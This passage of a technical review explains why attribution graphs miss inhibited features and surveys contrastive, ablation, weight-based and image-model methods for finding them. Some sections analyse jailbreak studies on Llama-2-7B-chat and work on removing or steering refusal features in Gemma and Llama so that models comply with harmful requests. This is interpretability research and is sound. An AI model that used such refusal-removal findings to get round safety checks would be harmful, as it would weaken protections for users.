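When Lindsey and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan, they traced a graph for one prompt and then looked up its features on the other by hand. Several methods instead include the comparison in the calculation, so a feature can get a score for being inactive on one input and active on another. These methods recover many of the features that an ordinary attribution graph omits, but a difference between two graphs does not show that anything was inhibited.

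### Scoring a feature by the change in its activation

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. They used pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". For each feature, they wanted to know how much this output would change if the model processed the first input but the feature took its value from the second. Running the model again for every feature would be slow, so they estimated the effect:

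estimated effect = (∂*m*/∂*a*) × (*a*₂ − *a*₁),

where *m* is the output, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the feature's activations on the first and second inputs, and ∂*m*/∂*a* is how fast the output changes with the activation, measured on the first input. Two forward passes through the model and one backward pass give the estimate for every feature at once.

In the worked example about the athlete, suppose the chat format contributes +3 to "can't answer" instead of +5, and the threshold is zero. With a famous name, "known entity" has an activation of 3 and contributes −9, so "can't answer" stays at 0. With an unknown name, "known entity" is at 0 and "can't answer" has an activation of 3. The weight from "can't answer" to the answer's logit is −0.6. On the famous name, activation times weight gives 0 × −0.6 = 0. The estimated effect of the change in activation between the two prompts is −0.6 × (3 − 0)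 = −1.8, which gives the inactive feature a nonzero score.

This comparison requires a second input. When Marks and colleagues have only one, they compare each feature's activation with zero instead, so inactive features again score zero.

### Why the suppressor can still score zero

The same estimate fails for the "known entity" feature. With the famous name, "can't answer" has a pre-activation of −6. Lowering "known entity" slightly leaves "can't answer" inactive and the output unchanged, so the gradient and the score are both zero. But lowering "known entity" from 3 to 0 would activate "can't answer" and reduce the answer's logit by 1.8.

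Marks and colleagues reduce this problem with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the two activations. In the example, the gradient is 1.8 when "known entity" is below 1 and zero when it is above 1. The average from 0 to 3 is 0.6, so the estimate is 0.6 × (0 − 3) = −1.8.

| Feature | Famous name | Unknown name | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | True effect |
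|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can't answer" | 0 | 3 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| "Known entity" | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1.8 | −1.8 |

The researchers used ten points, which would give about −2.2 for "known entity" here. In Pythia-70M, the plain gradient was accurate for most features but too low in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients were much more accurate. Steering attribution uses a similar sum but varies the strength of an injected vector instead of using a second prompt.

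Integrated gradients can still miss redundant suppressors. Suppose two suppressors in different layers can each keep the "can't answer" feature inactive on its own. The method has to change them separately because one may affect the other. Neither change alone activates the feature, so both suppressors score zero.

### Comparing a harmless prompt with an attack

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) compare whole graphs in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*. They trained transcoders for Llama-2-7B-chat, an older open model from Meta, and built graphs for 30 pairs of prompts. The first prompt in each pair is a harmless request, such as one to explain photosynthesis, and the second is a jailbreak attempt. Four of the 30 attempts succeeded.

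The researchers sort the features into those that stay, those that emerge under attack and those that the attack suppresses. A feature counts as suppressed if

*a*(harmless) > 0.005 and *a*(attack) < 0.5 × *a*(harmless).

They also count features with no good match in the attack graph, and they call the total "safety suppression".

The definition does not justify either word. It requires only a fall in activation, regardless of the feature's negative inputs, so it can't distinguish inhibition from a loss of positive input. Nor does it require the feature to be related to safety. A photosynthesis feature that stops activating because the second prompt is about a different subject also meets the definition. Because the first prompt is harmless, refusal features should already have low activation on it, so their activation can't fall much. Swain and Dutta used more suitable pairs, in which both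 prompts contained the same harmful request, and they estimated the inhibition separately.

A second experiment shows that the count depends strongly on the topic. In the original pairs, many attacks start from the subject of the harmless prompt and lead towards a harmful one. Wagle and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 pairs with unrelated subjects. The average number of "suppressed" features rose from 2.77 to 713.6, although the success rate fell from 13.3% to 8.4%. They attribute the rise to differences in graph size rather than to a change in the safety mechanism.

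The count was zero for 23 of the original 30 pairs and had no clear relationship with whether the attack succeeded. Wagle and colleagues take this as evidence that successful jailbreaks bypass safety features without switching them off. But the count doesn't track safety features, so it can't show that they stayed on. The graphs also cover only early layers, and the researchers' analysis suggests that computation relevant to safety continues in later layers.

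One of their measures did predict success. It takes the 20 strongest paths in the harmless graph and compares their strengths with those of the same paths in the attack graph. Its correlation with success was 0.46 overall and 0.87 among the ten attacks that switched from a harmless topic to a harmful one. Both figures are uncertain because only four attacks succeeded in total. The measure was exactly zero for all 500 unrelated pairs because the two graphs in each pair had no paths in common.

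The interventions don't test suppression either. For each successful attack, the researchers zeroed the three features that had emerged most strongly, and the model never went back to refusing. Testing suppression would require restoring features that had become inactive, and they did not restore any.

### What a missing node can mean

A feature can appear in one graph but not another for several reasons. The numbers in the table are invented, and the first three rows give the feature's positive and negative inputs.

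| What happened | First graph | Second graph | Inhibition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature lost its drive | +5, 0 | 0, 0 | No |
| A suppressor became active | +5, 0 | +5, −9 | Yes |
| Both | +5, 0 | +1, −5 | In part |
| The feature fell below the pruning cut-off | 10% of influence | 2% of influence | No |
| The feature fired at another position | Token 6 | Token 11 | No |

The second and third rows both end with a pre-activation of −4, so only the individual inputs can separate them. The change in pre-activation between two prompts is the sum of the changes in those inputs:

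change in *h* = change in positive inputs + change in negative inputs.

In the third row, the pre-activation falls by 9, of which 4 comes from lost drive and 5 from inhibition. A researcher can do this calculation for any feature in the first graph, including one that is silent in the second. They only need to do it for the features that change most, so it takes much less computation than adding every silent feature to a graph.

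Even this split doesn't fully explain the change. Each arrow depends on the prompt's attention patterns, so an input can shrink because a head attended elsewhere, even if the source feature stayed just as active. Lost drive can also result from inhibition earlier in the graph. On the Michael Jordan prompt, "known entity" features suppressed the "unknown name" features that would otherwise have supported "can't answer". If we looked only at the inputs to "can't answer", part of the change would look like lost drive.

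The fourth row arises because pruning depends on each feature's share of the influence. A feature whose activation and arrows are unchanged can still be pruned if another pathway grows and takes a larger share. Comparing activations before pruning avoids this.

Length causes a similar problem. A feature that fires at 2 on every token adds up to 20 over ten tokens and 80 over forty, with no change in what the model is doing. Marks and colleagues could compare their agreement sentences position by position because the sentences followed a template. For other text, they first summed the effects over all positions. Jailbreaks are often much longer than the plain request, so comparing the two means either matching positions that don't correspond or using totals that grow with the text.

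Wording also has its own effects. Comparing with rewordings that the model still refuses would help to isolate them, as it would for Swain and Dutta's jailbreaks.

### Keeping the prompt and editing the model

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, avoid differences in wording by using one prompt and changing the model. They edit a single fact in Gemma-2-2B with MEMIT, a method that makes small changes to the weights of several MLP layers. In their main example, the edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They then trace graphs for the original and edited models on the same prompt, using the same cross-layer transcoder for both, and compare each feature at each position:

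δ = (*a*(edited) − *a*(original)) / the larger of the two activations.

A feature with δ = 1 has *appeared*, because it was silent in the original model. A feature with δ = −1 has *disappeared*.

These labels are close to useless on their own. Across 500 edits, 94.4% of the features in the edited graph had appeared and 27.2% of those in the original graph had disappeared. The edited graphs must therefore typically have been more than ten times as large as the originals, and one fact about a city or a company can't account for most of that growth.

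Friedman and Song therefore use control prompts about other subjects, whose facts the edit should not have changed, to estimate how much activations change for reasons unrelated to the edited fact. They measure how much each feature's activation changes between the two models on these prompts, then keep only the features that change more on the edited prompt than 99% of features do on the control prompts. This leaves 14.0% of the edited graph as features that gained activation and 3.2% of the original graph as features that lost it. They have not systematically tested other cut-offs.

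In the Eiffel Tower example, the highest-ranked features make sense. Those that disappeared include one that fires on "Louvre Museum in Paris" and one for the French Revolution, while those that appeared include features for Rome, Roman antiquity and the papacy. But some top features recur across up to a dozen of 25 unrelated edits, and two of these are in the layers and at the position where MEMIT writes. The recurring features probably reflect the editing method rather than any particular fact.

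The researchers also tested groups of features in the original model on 24 edits. They set the top 5% of appeared features to multiples of their edited values and measured how much the new answer's logit rose. Then they did the reverse with disappeared features and the old answer. For comparison, they used groups of the same size chosen by influence in an ordinary graph. All changes are relative to the average logit.

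| Features changed | Chosen by Circuit-Diff | Chosen by influence |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared, no cut-off | +10.0 | +5.9 |
| Appeared, with cut-off | +8.2 | +4.9 |
| Disappeared, no cut-off | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Disappeared, with cut-off | −24.8 | −35.3 |

The comparison helped most with the features that appeared. This makes sense because they were inactive in the original model, so finding them requires a second graph. An ordinary graph already includes the features that disappeared, since they were active in the original model.

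None of this shows why the Paris features stopped activating. The edit may have removed their input, or the new Rome features may inhibit them. Friedman and Song do not distinguish between these explanations, although they could by examining the arrows into an inactive feature. The transcoder could also be the cause, since it was trained to describe the original model. A score for how much of the model's computation the transcoder captures fell by about 0.3 on edited prompts but hardly changed on control prompts. Some features may therefore have disappeared because the transcoder describes the edited model's computation poorly.

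### Graphs of what training changed

Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, changes far more than one fact. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, train a dictionary on the change itself. They keep the original model's MLP and add a sparse set of features, the adapter, that learns whatever the fine-tuned MLP does differently:

fine-tuned MLP output ≈ original MLP output + adapter output.

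Each adapter feature therefore describes an effect of the training. The adapters need only 0.1 to 10 active features per token at each layer, compared with 20 to 200 for typical dictionaries that describe a whole MLP.

Hu and colleagues used this to study why a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought, keeps interrupting itself with words such as "Wait". They built their graphs from a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B that replaces the fine-tuned MLPs with the original MLPs plus the adapter. In one case, this version had reached 70, the correct answer to a competition problem, and could have stopped, but its most likely next token was "Wait". In the graph, features that promote hesitation words receive input from features that fire on the chat format and directly from the text. The graph contains no features for checking the answer and no meaningful arrow from the "70".

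Removing the two groups of features, about 5,600 of 229,000, cut "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 uses per thousand tokens and roughly halved response length. Accuracy held up on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth. The researchers also added the features to a hybrid model that had the fine-tuned attention layers but the original MLPs. Adding both groups restored the full rate of "wait", while adding either group alone gave at most 1.5 uses per thousand tokens.

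The graph supports the conclusion that training did not add checking features to the MLPs, but not the broader conclusion that the model hesitates without checking anything. Hu and colleagues note that the original MLPs may already do some checking. In their graphs, the adapter's features interact through the original model, so an arrow between two of these features can pass through the original MLPs. A positive arrow could therefore include a step in which one unit turns down a suppressor of another. The graphs also do not explain changes to attention.

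The adapter is useful for studying absences because it can turn something the model stopped doing into an active feature, which a graph can include. Suppose the original MLP adds 2 in some direction and the fine-tuned MLP adds nothing. The adapter must then write −2 to cancel the original output. This −2 isn't evidence of inhibition, because the fine-tuned model may have just stopped adding 2 without containing anything that subtracts it.

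### Prompts near the boundary

Comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones mixes refusal with everything else that distinguishes the two groups, such as their topics and vocabulary. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CRaFT*, instead look for single prompts on which the model could go either way. They studied Gemma-3-1B-it, whose refusals usually begin with "I" and whose compliant responses usually begin with "Okay". They scored each harmful prompt by the smaller of the two probabilities:

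boundary score = min(*P*("I"), *P*("Okay")).

The score is highest when each token has a probability of about 50%. Kim and colleagues traced graphs for the 100 highest-scoring prompts and ranked features by their total influence on the two tokens. They then steered the top feature on separate harmful requests and measured how often a classifier judged the response unsafe. Without steering, the classifier judged 5% of responses unsafe.

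| How they chose the feature | Ranked by activation | Ranked by influence |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between harmful and harmless prompts | 3% | 34% |
| Prompts near the boundary | 5% | 62% |

A strong response to harmful prompts was thus a poor sign that a feature controls refusal, which is another reason to distrust a label such as "safety suppression" when it is based only on activation. However, each figure comes from steering a single feature, so the table compares four features and gives only a rough idea of how well the selection methods work in general.

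Boundary prompts also suit attribution graphs. Both tokens are probable enough to get output nodes, so the graph can include arrows to the response that the model didn't give. The pathway to that response is probably still partly active, and graphs show partial inhibition better than complete inhibition. The influence score sums absolute values, though, so a researcher has to check the signs of the arrows to tell features that support refusal from those that oppose it.

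The weakness is that these are not the prompts that most need explaining. When a jailbreak succeeds easily, the probability of refusal may be close to zero and the refusal features may be inactive. A graph from the boundary can suggest which features to look up on such a prompt, as the Batkin graph did for Jordan, but a different mechanism may keep those features completely inactive.

### Tracing a concept instead of a word

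All of these methods explain a choice of words or a difference between two models. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, change what the graph explains. A linear probe is a direction in the model's activity that researchers use to measure a concept, such as toxicity. Its score is

*S* = θ · *x*,

where *x* is the residual stream at one layer and position, and θ is the average activity on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. Their method, Concept-Targeted Attribution, traces back from this score in place of an output token's logit. It can therefore explain why a model recognised a quotation as toxic when the next word is perfectly polite.

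The two kinds of graph contain different features. Palit and colleagues traced both graphs for the same prompts on Gemma-2-2B and removed the features that appeared only in the probe's graph.

| Concept | Probe score before | Probe score after | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 | 0% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 | 0% |

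Removing the features that were only in the token's graph had the opposite effect, changing the next token in 92% to 100% of cases and barely affecting the probe scores.

Making a graph for a probe's score is a partial way to study a concept that stayed weak or absent. An unlikely output token usually has no node, but a probe has a score on every prompt, however low. The graph for a low score can include active features with negative arrows to the concept. In the "reasoning" row, Palit and colleagues say that the probe detects the absence of a reasoning signal, and removing features moved the score towards zero.

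A negative score can still indicate that a concept is present, because the probe separates the two classes at the midpoint between their average scores, which may not be zero. If that midpoint were −25, a score of −21.4 would fall on the "reasoning" side.

Negative arrows to a probe can also appear without one concept suppressing another. In Llama-3.2-1B, the sentiment probe measured positive sentiment, and the test prompts were all negative. Removing the features that were only in the probe's graph raised the score from −0.47 to 2.40, so those features had been lowering it. But features for negative sentiment would lower the score anyway, because the probe's direction runs from negative to positive. This resembles the opposite pairs that Bal found in dictionaries, where the presence of one concept looks like the suppression of another.

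The larger limitation is that the nodes are still only active features. If a concept stayed weak because the features that normally produce it never fired, the graph omits those features, as an ordinary graph would.

Combining the probe with a second input would fill this gap. Suppose a feature is silent on the original prompt but has an activation of 3 on a second prompt where the concept is strong, and its weight to the probe's direction is 2. The formula from Marks and colleagues gives it a score of 2 × (3 − 0) = 6. For the Haiku jailbreak, a researcher could use a probe for harmful requests as the output and the plain request as the second input. The features for making the weapon, which were silent on the weapon's name in the jailbreak, could then get a score. The researcher would probably need integrated gradients, since the "harmful request" features between them and the probe were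 also barely active.

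## Searching for inhibition by removing features and by reading weights

Comparing prompts or models works only if a researcher can find an input on which the missing feature fires. Without such an input, a researcher can remove active features from the model and see whether inactive ones switch on, or look for negative weights between features, which are the same on every prompt. Both methods can uncover real inhibition, but removal misses redundant suppressors, and the usual way of filtering weights discards the strongest inhibition.

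### Features that are "one ablation away"

Ameisen and colleagues proposed looking for silent features that a single ablation would switch on. They did not carry out the search, but it would work roughly like this:

1. Run the model on the prompt and list the active features.
2. Set one active feature to zero and run the later layers again.
3. Record any feature that was silent before and now fires.
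4. Restore the first feature and repeat with the next one on the list.
5. Measure how much each newly active feature changes the output, and discard those that make no difference.

On the Michael Jordan prompt, setting a "known entity" feature to zero could activate the "can't answer" feature and so reveal the inhibition, even if nobody had thought to compare Jordan with Batkin. Features with no excitatory input would stay inactive, provided the researcher sets features to zero and not to negative values.

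The number of runs depends on how many features are active, not on how many are silent. At 235 active features per token, searching a 20-token prompt to Claude 3.5 Haiku takes up to 4,700 partial runs of the model. This is a lot of computation for one prompt, but far less than tracing the inputs to 30 million silent features at every position.

Arithmetic can replace some of these runs. As long as attention patterns stay fixed, removing a source *s* just takes its arrow away from the target's pre-activation. A silent target *t* is then one ablation away if

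*h*(*t*) − *A*(*s*→*t*) > the target's threshold.

The left side for "can't answer" in the worked example is −4 − (−9) = 5. This shortcut covers only direct arrows, so it would miss a feature that inhibits "can't answer" indirectly by activating "known entity".

### Suppressors that back each other up

The search fails when removing any one suppressor leaves enough suppression to keep the feature inactive. Suppose a feature with a threshold of zero receives +6 from the features that drive it, −7 from one suppressor and −8 from another, so its pre-activation is −9. Removing the first suppressor raises this to −2, and removing only the second raises it to −1, so the feature stays inactive both times. It fires only when both are removed. The table compares this case with two weaker combinations, using the same threshold.

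| Suppressors | Nothing removed | First removed | Second removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 and −3 | −1 | fires at +3 | fires at +2 | fires at +6 |
| −7 and −3 | −4 | fires at +3 | −1 | fires at +6 |
| −7 and −8 | −9 | −2 | −1 | fires at +6 |

In the first row, the feature fires at 3 without the first suppressor and at 2 without the second, so single ablations find both. They find only one suppressor in the second row and neither in the third. The search is therefore least reliable for the features that the model suppresses most securely.

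Removing features in pairs would solve the third case, but 4,700 features form about 11 million pairs and 17 billion triples. Suppression can also be spread across many more features. When Macar and colleagues reset the evidence carriers in Gemma3-27B, no small group of carriers was necessary for detection.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe this problem in terms of logic gates. If several connections into a component form an AND gate, removing any one of them nearly eliminates the component's effect on the output. In an OR gate, the effect remains until all the connections are removed, and in an ADDER gate, it shrinks with each removal. Chen and colleagues study connections that support an output, but the same logic applies to suppressors that keep a feature inactive. Suppressors of −4 and −3 form an AND gate, because the feature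 stays inactive only if both are present. Suppressors of −7 and −8 form an OR gate, because either is enough to keep it inactive.

The researchers compare two ways of finding these gates. *Noising* starts from a normal run and disrupts one connection at a time, which finds AND and ADDER gates but can miss OR gates. *Denoising* starts from a run on an altered input and restores one normal connection at a time, which finds OR and ADDER gates but can miss AND gates. Connections that appear only under denoising should therefore belong to OR gates. In GPT-2 small, removing one such connection barely changed the output, as expected for an OR gate.

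The one-ablation search is a form of noising. Denoising would start with both suppressors, −7 and −8, switched off and the feature firing at 6. Restoring either one would silence the feature, so the test would find both. But the researcher first has to switch off the suppressors without switching off whatever drives the feature. The prompt about Michael Batkin does this for "can't answer", so this way of handling redundant suppressors again relies on a contrast pair.

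### Quiet components that removal switches on

Experiments on real models show that removing active components can activate quiet ones. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Attention heads called Name Movers copy the right name to the output. When the researchers knocked out all the Name Movers at once, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Of the eight heads with the largest effect after the knockout, only four had closely resembled Name Movers beforehand. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network.

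This result led them to propose a stricter test for any account of a circuit. A circuit *C* is *complete* if it keeps behaving like the full model *M* when a researcher removes the same parts from both:

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| is small for every subset *K* of *C*,

where *F* is the average difference between the two names' logits. A circuit without the backup heads fails this test. Removing the Name Movers would cripple the circuit but hardly affect the model. An attribution graph can fail in the same way, since it has no nodes for silent features that would take over.

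Refusal also has backup features. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of sparse autoencoder features whose removal stops Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B from refusing harmful requests. Of the supposedly critical features they found, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma had been inactive on the prompts tested. Although removing an inactive feature should have no effect, leaving these features out of the ablation reduced the number of prompts on which the model complied from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. The researchers infer that removing the active features activates the inactive ones, which then sustain the refusal. They call this a hydra effect.

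A one-at-a-time search could easily have missed these features. Prakash and colleagues found them by removing a large group of features, chosen for its similarity to a refusal direction, and then trimming it. But the features may be responding to the ablation itself, not to harmful content. In Llama, 74% of the redundant features became active on special tokens once the active set was removed, and about 97% of those fired on the beginning-of-text token. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so activity at the first token can't depend on the request.

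The redundant features could still influence refusal, because later tokens can attend to the first token. When the researchers strongly activated these features on Gemma's opening marker, the model refused to discuss the benefits of meditation. In Llama, the same test produced only stray instances of "no".

Work on Geneformer, the model trained on gene activity, indicates how much computation a systematic search takes. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports 52,116 effects from ablating 120 features in 200 cells, which took 24,776 runs and 7.5 hours. About a fifth of these effects were releases from suppression, and the share ranged from 11% to 35% across the paper's four combinations of model, dictionary and cell type. The effects are changes in activation, so they don't show how many of the released features had been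 silent.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, then ablated all 4,065 features that were active often enough in one layer. The experiment covered 20 cells and three later layers, took 17.7 hours, and produced 1,393,850 effects. Eight of the 20 features with the most effects had no biological label, so a search limited to labeled features would have missed them.

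Kendiukhov also removed features in pairs and triples. The combined effect averaged 0.74 of the sum of the separate effects for pairs and 0.59 for triples. Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy, but redundancy that hides suppressors would make the combined effect larger than the sum, because removing a suppressor of −7 or −8 alone does nothing, while removing both does a lot. For triples, the combined effect exceeded the sum in only 7 of 5,000 cases. Single ablations might therefore miss little in Geneformer, but the test covered just eight triples. Decreases also can't add up in full once a feature reaches zero, which would lower the ratios.

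### Weights that don't depend on the prompt

The weights between features exist whether or not the features fire, so a researcher could in principle list the strongest negative weights into "can't answer" without running any prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues use *virtual weights*, which measure how closely the direction that a source feature writes matches the direction that a target feature reads:

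*V*(*s*→*t*) = (the sum of *d*(*s*, ℓ) over layers ℓ) · *e*(*t*),

where *d*(*s*, ℓ) is what the source writes to layer ℓ and *e*(*t*) is the set of weights with which the target reads the residual stream. The sum runs from the source's layer to the one before the target's. Multiplying *V* by the source's activation gives the part of an arrow that passes directly through the residual stream. Virtual weights leave out the part that passes through attention, because it changes with the prompt.

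Many virtual weights have no function. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that when features outnumber dimensions, their directions can't all be at right angles. Reading one feature then also picks up others that overlap with it, which is called interference. For example, three features in a plane are furthest apart at 120 degrees, where each has a weight of −0.5 to the other two. These weights look like inhibition, but they arise only because a plane has too few dimensions to keep three features at right angles.

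*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) says that Anthropic's researchers turned to attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference. In its toy models, real and interference weights can overlap in size, so discarding the small ones doesn't solve the problem. A more principled test is to remove each weight and see whether the model's predictions get worse. But the number of weights to test grows with the square of the number of features, and 30 million features have hundreds of trillions of possible connections.

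Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust each virtual weight by how much the two features fire together. They call the result *target-weighted expected residual attribution*, or TWERA:

TWERA(*s*→*t*) = (E[*a*(*t*) × *a*(*s*)] / E[*a*(*t*)]) × *V*(*s*→*t*),

where E is an average over a large sample of text. In their 18-layer model, a feature that promotes the names of games had large virtual weights to many unrelated features. Ranking its connections by TWERA removed many of these and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee.

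### How the filter loses inhibition

If a source feature reduces its target's activation to zero whenever it is active, at least one of the two is zero on every token. The average of their product is then zero, so TWERA is also zero, however strong the weight between them.

Suppose a source feature has a weight of −3 to a target. The source has an activation of 3 on 400 of 1,000 tokens, so it contributes −9 on those tokens, and it is inactive on the other 600. The rows below differ only in how strongly other features drive the target.

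| Drive when the source is silent | Drive when the source is active | Target's activation when the source is active | Role of the weight | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | +10 | 1 | Weakens the target | −0.56 |
| +5 | +5 | 0 | Silences the target | 0 |
| +5 | 0 | 0 | None | 0 |

TWERA detects the partial inhibition but scores complete suppression the same as a weight that never matters. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that TWERA handles inhibition poorly and that any filter based on co-occurrence will miss important inhibitory weights. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that the score depends on the dataset used to measure co-occurrence, which makes it a less reliable description of the weights themselves.

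Real weights show the same ambiguity. Ameisen and colleagues took 1,000 features from the 18-layer model and checked which of their connections joined features that fired together at least once in about 150 million tokens. Large negative weights stood out among the connections between features that never fired together. They note that this would happen even without interference, because a strong negative weight can prevent the target feature from firing.

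Large negative weights between features can also be a result of the features never occurring together, rather than the cause. Olah and colleagues trained a toy model on two sets of features that never occurred together in the data. The weights between the sets varied more than those within them, and some were very large and negative. A large negative weight between two features that never fire together therefore does not prove that one inhibits the other.

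Ameisen and colleagues also tried selecting individual features instead of pairs. To study addition in Haiku, they kept the features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition prompts, and could interpret most of the remaining connections. This filter can keep both a suppressor and its target even if they never fire together. In a large set of questions about athletes, for example, "known entity" would fire often enough on the famous names and "can't answer" on the unknown ones, so the filter would keep the weight between them. The researcher still has to include some prompts on which the target fires.

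### Scoring a weight by what would happen without it

A later method can distinguish complete suppression from a weight that does nothing. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and expanded it into about 331 million virtual weights. They measured each weight's *effectiveness* (how much it changes the model's output probabilities) and *helpfulness* (how much worse the model's predictions get without it).

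To find the effectiveness of a weight *w* into a feature, they first calculate how much the weight changes the feature's activation:

Δ*a*(*t*) = *a*(*t*) − JumpReLU(*h*(*t*) − *a*(*s*) × *w*).

The last term is the activation the target would have without the weight. On the tokens where the source is active, the three rows of the table give −9, −5 and 0. The weight that switches off its target now gets a substantial score, while the weight with no role still gets zero. Turner and colleagues note that a simpler version that considers only active targets would miss inhibition that switches a feature off.

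This calculation is essentially the one-ablation search applied to weights, so it can also miss redundant suppressors. If suppressors of −7 and −8 are both active, neither gets any credit. But Turner and colleagues average their scores over about 537 million tokens, so each suppressor can still get credit from any tokens where it acts alone.

The method identified real inhibition in a feature that fires mainly on line breaks in code. The feature's largest positive weights come from token positions, but these are misleading because an opposing input through attention almost cancels them. Its weight from the line break is small. The most effective weights include strong negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Attention provides similar input on line breaks and other whitespace, so the feature depends on these negative weights to stay mostly inactive where there is no line break.

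The estimate is less suited to weights from features to output tokens. For these, Turner and colleagues use

effectiveness = ½ × *w*² × E[*a*(*s*)² × *p* × (1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the output token's probability with the weight in place. If the weight has already pushed *p* close to zero, its score can be close to zero too. Suppose a token would have a probability of 50%, but an arrow of −9 reduces it to about 0.012%. The formula gives 0.005 nats (the unit in which the researchers measure the model's loss), whereas removing the weight would change the output distribution by about 0.69 nats.

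This may help explain an exception in their results. They compared the damage from removing weights in order of effectiveness with the damage from removing them in order of size. Ordering by effectiveness worked far better for every group except negative weights from features to output tokens. Their exact formula for helpfulness does capture this kind of suppression. It takes little computation for weights that lead directly to output tokens, but a lot for other weights.

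Removing the least effective 70% of weights increased the loss by only about 0.01 nats. But nearly half of a random sample of weights had positive average helpfulness, so filtering still leaves far too many to read individually. The researchers say their measures don't scale well to frontier models. The model also has only one layer of features, so no feature feeds into another, and the study could not test a case like "known entity" inhibiting "can't answer".

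*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) combines the overlap between features with data on how the features are used to separate interference that strengthens a feature from interference that weakens it. Its theory assumes that the set of active features stays fixed, so it doesn't cover one feature switching another off.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) addresses the problem of weights that act together. The method learns a ranking of weights by setting all those below a cut-off to zero at once and measuring the loss. On a toy model with a 128-by-128 grid of virtual weights, it filtered out enough interference to bring the loss below the original model's. Removing two redundant suppressors together would let their target activate, so the ranking should keep at least one of them if this harms predictions. It need not keep both, because one is enough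 to hold the target at zero.

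## Absent concepts in image models

The searches described so far look for a feature that stayed inactive. Research on inhibition in image models has mostly tried to explain active neurons instead, specifically those that fire partly because something is missing from the image. Haiku's "can't answer" features behave similarly on the Michael Batkin question, where they fire partly because no "known entity" feature is active to inhibit them. An attribution graph would omit these inactive "known entity" features too.

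### Defining an encoded absence

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this relationship an *encoded absence*. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation:

*f*(image with the concept) < *f*(same image without it).

A network can build such a neuron by giving it a source of positive input and a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept. Without the positive input, it would be inactive whether or not the concept was present. The positive input can come from another concept, an average over the previous layer or a constant bias. For example, a neuron that helps to recognise Irish setters could receive positive input from a setter's snout and negative input from the snouts of other breeds.

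Under this broad definition, a drop from 3 to 2.9 counts as much as a drop from 3 to 0, so almost any neuron with negative weights will encode the absence of something. Asking how much a given absence affects the network's output is more informative.

### Why attribution misses it, and two remedies

For images, attribution methods score each pixel by how much it raised or lowered an output. Scores can be negative, but only for things in the picture. A photograph of an Irish setter doesn't normally include a spaniel's snout, so when people use the photograph to explain the "Irish setter" output, there are no snout pixels to score negatively.

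Feature visualisation has the same weakness. It finds or generates the images that most activate a neuron, and these images contain as little as possible of anything that inhibits the neuron.

Hesse and colleagues propose a change to each method. *Non-target attribution* calculates the scores for one class on images of other classes. For example, the snout in a photograph of a spaniel can get a negative score for "Irish setter". *Feature visualisation through minimisation* looks for the images that give a neuron its lowest value. It uses the value before the activation function because a ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so all images that inhibit the neuron would give the same value.

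### A motion detector

Hesse and colleagues first tested these changes on a model of how flies see motion, the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector. The detector subtracts leftward motion from rightward motion, so it responds to rightward motion only when there is little leftward motion. This helps a fly distinguish rightward motion from an approaching predator, which produces motion in several directions.

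The researchers built a small network by hand that reads two consecutive video frames. Its first layer measures motion in each direction. One output then subtracts leftward from rightward motion, and the other averages the two. If each motion has a strength of 1, the outputs are as follows:

| Video | Rightward minus leftward | Average of both |
|---|---|---|
| Rightward motion only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Motion in both directions | 0 | 1 |

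Integrated gradients and the most activating patch both highlighted rightward motion for the first output. This explanation is correct, but it would be the same for an output that ignored leftward motion. When the researchers calculated the first output's attribution on the video with motion in both directions, the leftward motion got a negative score, and the least activating patch also showed leftward motion. For the second output, the lowest activation was zero, which correctly indicates that nothing inhibits it.

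The researchers chose the weights in this experiment themselves, so it tests the methods but not whether networks learn to encode absences. To test that, they trained another small network to detect whether an image contained a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive weight from red and blue pixels and a negative weight from green ones, which matches the construction above. The other output learned to encode the absence of red pixels, even though these were equally common in both classes, so a learned absence may carry no information about the class.

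### Pasting patches into photographs

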